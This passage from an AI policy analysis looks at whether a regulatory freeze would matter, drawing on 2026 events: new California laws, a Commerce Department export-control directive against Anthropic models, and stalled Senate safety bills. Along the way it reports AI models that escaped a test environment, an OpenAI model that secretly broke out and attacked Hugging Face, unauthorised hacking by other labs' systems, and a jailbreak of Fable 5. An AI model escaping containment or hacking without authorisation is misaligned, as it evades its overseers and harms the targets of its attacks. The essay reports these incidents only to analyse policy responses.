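California added two more laws in September 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 directs a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 directs the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law includes the "kill switch" requirement of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A freeze would leave both laws in force, but the agency still has to implement them. If that requires new regulations, a freeze beginning now would leave no organisation authorised to carry out the assessments under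 SB 813.

China already controls public releases of generative AI. Its 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. But the rules mostly cover the content of chatbots' answers, and they exempt models not offered to the Chinese public. They would largely not apply to an unreleased model that broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July.

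US federal law contains very little AI policy to freeze. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected AI bills in Congress, listed only one as enacted as of February 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Federal policy on frontier models consists mainly of executive orders, which a new president can revoke on the first day in office. A freeze would keep the current orders in force through 2050.

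### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get access to it. No law required this restriction, and the model had not caused a disaster. But by early May, the Trump administration was considering whether to require the Pentagon to safety-test any AI model deployed to federal, state or local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), which linked this change in thinking to Mythos.

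On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order seeking voluntary government review of new AI models before release. He had been due to sign it in May but put it off, worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final one gave it 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models. The order was still a real change for this administration, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls it the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing how advanced AI systems can affect security.

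On June 9, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even though the order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed licensing. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

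The concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised it, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

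The department cited two existing powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found the use of both powers novel in several ways:

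- The department had previously aimed its controls at a model's weights or source code. This time it treated the model itself as a controlled technology.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same department had said that remote access to software was not an export.
- It used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person in the world.

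A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The government then backed down in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "trusted partners," including American organisations that run critical infrastructure. On June 30, with the lawsuit still pending, it ended the controls on both models. The directive had lasted 18 days. It also had influence beyond Anthropic. On June 26 another developer said it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, which carried more weight because the government had just shut down a competitor's product.

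The directive counts as reactive regulation if "rule" and "incident" are defined loosely. It was binding, and officials issued it in response to a newly revealed jailbreak. But the jailbreak had done no known harm, and the directive applied to only one company and left no lasting rule. It is better described as a reactive use of an existing power, which would be allowed again only under the loose reading of a freeze.

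Even under the loose reading, the government could lose powers during a freeze, because courts would still rule on existing law. If a judge ruled that export-control law does not cover remote access to AI models, the government would lose the fastest tool it has used so far, and Congress could not pass the Remote Access Security Act to restore it.

### Congress after the July break-ins

On July 21, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the attack on Hugging Face in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. By August 10, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), also listed unauthorised hacking by systems from Anthropic and Meta. It reported that lawmakers were demanding testimony from the companies' chief executives.

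In early August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. The deadline came from the June order, not the break-ins, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House chose to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and had not published them by September 10. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Nobody outside the process can judge how much the tests reduce risk, or whether any company has changed a model because of them.

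Congress came closer to binding rules in September, when Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a law would give the government a statutory basis for the power it claimed in June by stretching export controls.

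The sources LaCasse cites attributed the bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If they are right, his warning influenced senators more than the break-ins did, though the break-ins may have made it easier to believe. Other bills also predated the summer's events. Lawmakers drafted one before the Hugging Face attack was disclosed, then cited the attack when they presented it. Silicon Canals concludes that the attack strengthened an existing argument for the bill.

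Obstacles to legislation seemed weaker than usual. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company 16 questions about the attack and called its conduct "reckless." A broad set of organisations asked the Senate for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits in a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

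The bill stalled anyway. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. On September 29, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they doubted that the senators would even introduce a bill before the elections. A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, although the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

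### A near miss in October

The next scare involved PHP, an old programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for critical flaws that security researchers had found with help from AI models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes.

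No new binding rule appears to have followed by early December. Six weeks is very little time to make one, and it isn't obvious what the rule would have been. AI helped defenders find the flaws first, and no mass attack had come to light by late October. The episode could be seen as a reason to restrict models that are good at hacking or to give them to more defenders. It was a warning about how much damage AI could help attackers do, but legislators had no obvious culprit.

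### Attempts to freeze state laws

Congress has considered partial freezes. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The moratorium would have been narrower than a policy freeze because it would have left Congress and other countries free to act. But it would have gone further within the states, since a policy freeze keeps existing laws in force and the moratorium would have suspended many of them.

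The failed moratorium on state AI laws also offers a rare check on what a policy freeze would have prevented. California enacted SB 53 three months after the Senate vote, New York enacted the RAISE Act three months after that, and California's laws on independent assessment and auditors followed in September 2026. In its first 15 months or so, the moratorium would have blocked or disabled nearly every binding American rule written specifically for frontier models. Anyone who predicted in July 2025 that little policy was coming would have missed these state laws, though the prediction was right about Congress.

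In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so on March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws.

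The case for one national standard is mostly about cost and speed. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that companies cannot keep up with global competition if they have to build systems for the whole country under constantly diverging rules. It adds that a single standard would give investors and consumers more confidence, and that each month of delay lets more states pass their own laws. The argument also has some merit for safety, because frontier models are national products and a good federal law would cover developers that no state law reaches.

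The organisations that signed the September letter wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The trade would be riskier still because state protections would end when the federal law took effect, while an agency might need years more to finish the federal standards.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would restrict state laws on AI development for three years rather than the ten proposed in 2025. In exchange, it would create federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the news of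 Mythos's hacking abilities was a reason she joined, according to LawAI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators' draft offered more, including the power to block a model, but it would also have overridden state laws.

A policy freeze would stop all of these bills, which is a benefit for someone who thinks the state laws are valuable and expects Congress to replace them with something weaker. In the formula with warning shots, that person would count the bills under harmful policies, g × b, while someone who expects a federal duty of care and a blocking power would count them under e × q. The September draft combined a stronger federal rule with the removal of state rules, so even its net effect on risk is open to dispute.

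### How much of the response was new law

| Response | Kind | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Company decision | Followed evidence of the model's hacking ability |
| Executive order, June 2 | Voluntary scheme | Followed Mythos Preview |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 12 | Existing power, used in a new way | Followed a reported jailbreak |
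| White House testing framework, August | Voluntary scheme | Ordered before the July break-ins |
| EU enforcement powers, August | Scheduled part of a 2024 law | None |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, September | New law | Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025 |
| Senate safety bill, September | Not passed | Followed the break-ins and a resignation |

None of the new binding laws was clearly caused by an incident. The summer's events may have helped California's two bills pass, but the bills were already more than a year old. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and added duties for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, which was a surprise rather than an accident. So far, r0 (the chance of rules without a warning shot) has been higher for modest rules than people who expect no policy movement would predict. There is little evidence yet that r1, the chance of strong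 rules after a warning shot, is high.

That supports the second view of a freeze, but only slightly, because too little time has passed. The drug law of 1962 came within three months of the news about thalidomide, but the ozone treaty came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Suppose someone in July 2026 thought it equally likely that governments answer 80% of warning shots with strong rules or only 5%, and expected a quarter of such rules to arrive within five months. After five months without any, they should lower the probability they give to the 80% rate from 50% to about 45%, and their overall estimate of r1 from 43% to 39%. If they expected nine-tenths of such rules to arrive within two years, and there were still none by July 2028, the probability they give to the 80% rate should fall to about 23%.

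The content of the new laws also supports the second view. Most of the American laws require developers to publish plans, report incidents or let outsiders examine a model. These duties could give governments earlier warning, but they don't by themselves prevent a dangerous release, and they probably contribute little to e directly. The EU's power to have a model withdrawn could contribute much more. The Commission has held that power for only four months, and a freeze would leave it in place.

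The quickest protection in 2026 came from Anthropic's own decision in April and from an old export-control law in June. Under the loose reading, a freeze would allow both again. Neither lasted long. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public within about two months, and the government dropped its export-control directive after 18 days. Protection that lasts for years after a future incident would probably require new law.

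The incidents did lead to preparation for new laws. By the autumn, the House had a detailed draft, senators from both parties had discussed a power to block models, and a leading developer was asking for mandatory rules. In other fields, disasters led to quick laws mainly where someone had already done this kind of work, so r1 may be higher for the next warning shot than for the last one. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. A freeze that began on January 1 would take effect two days before the new Congress first met.
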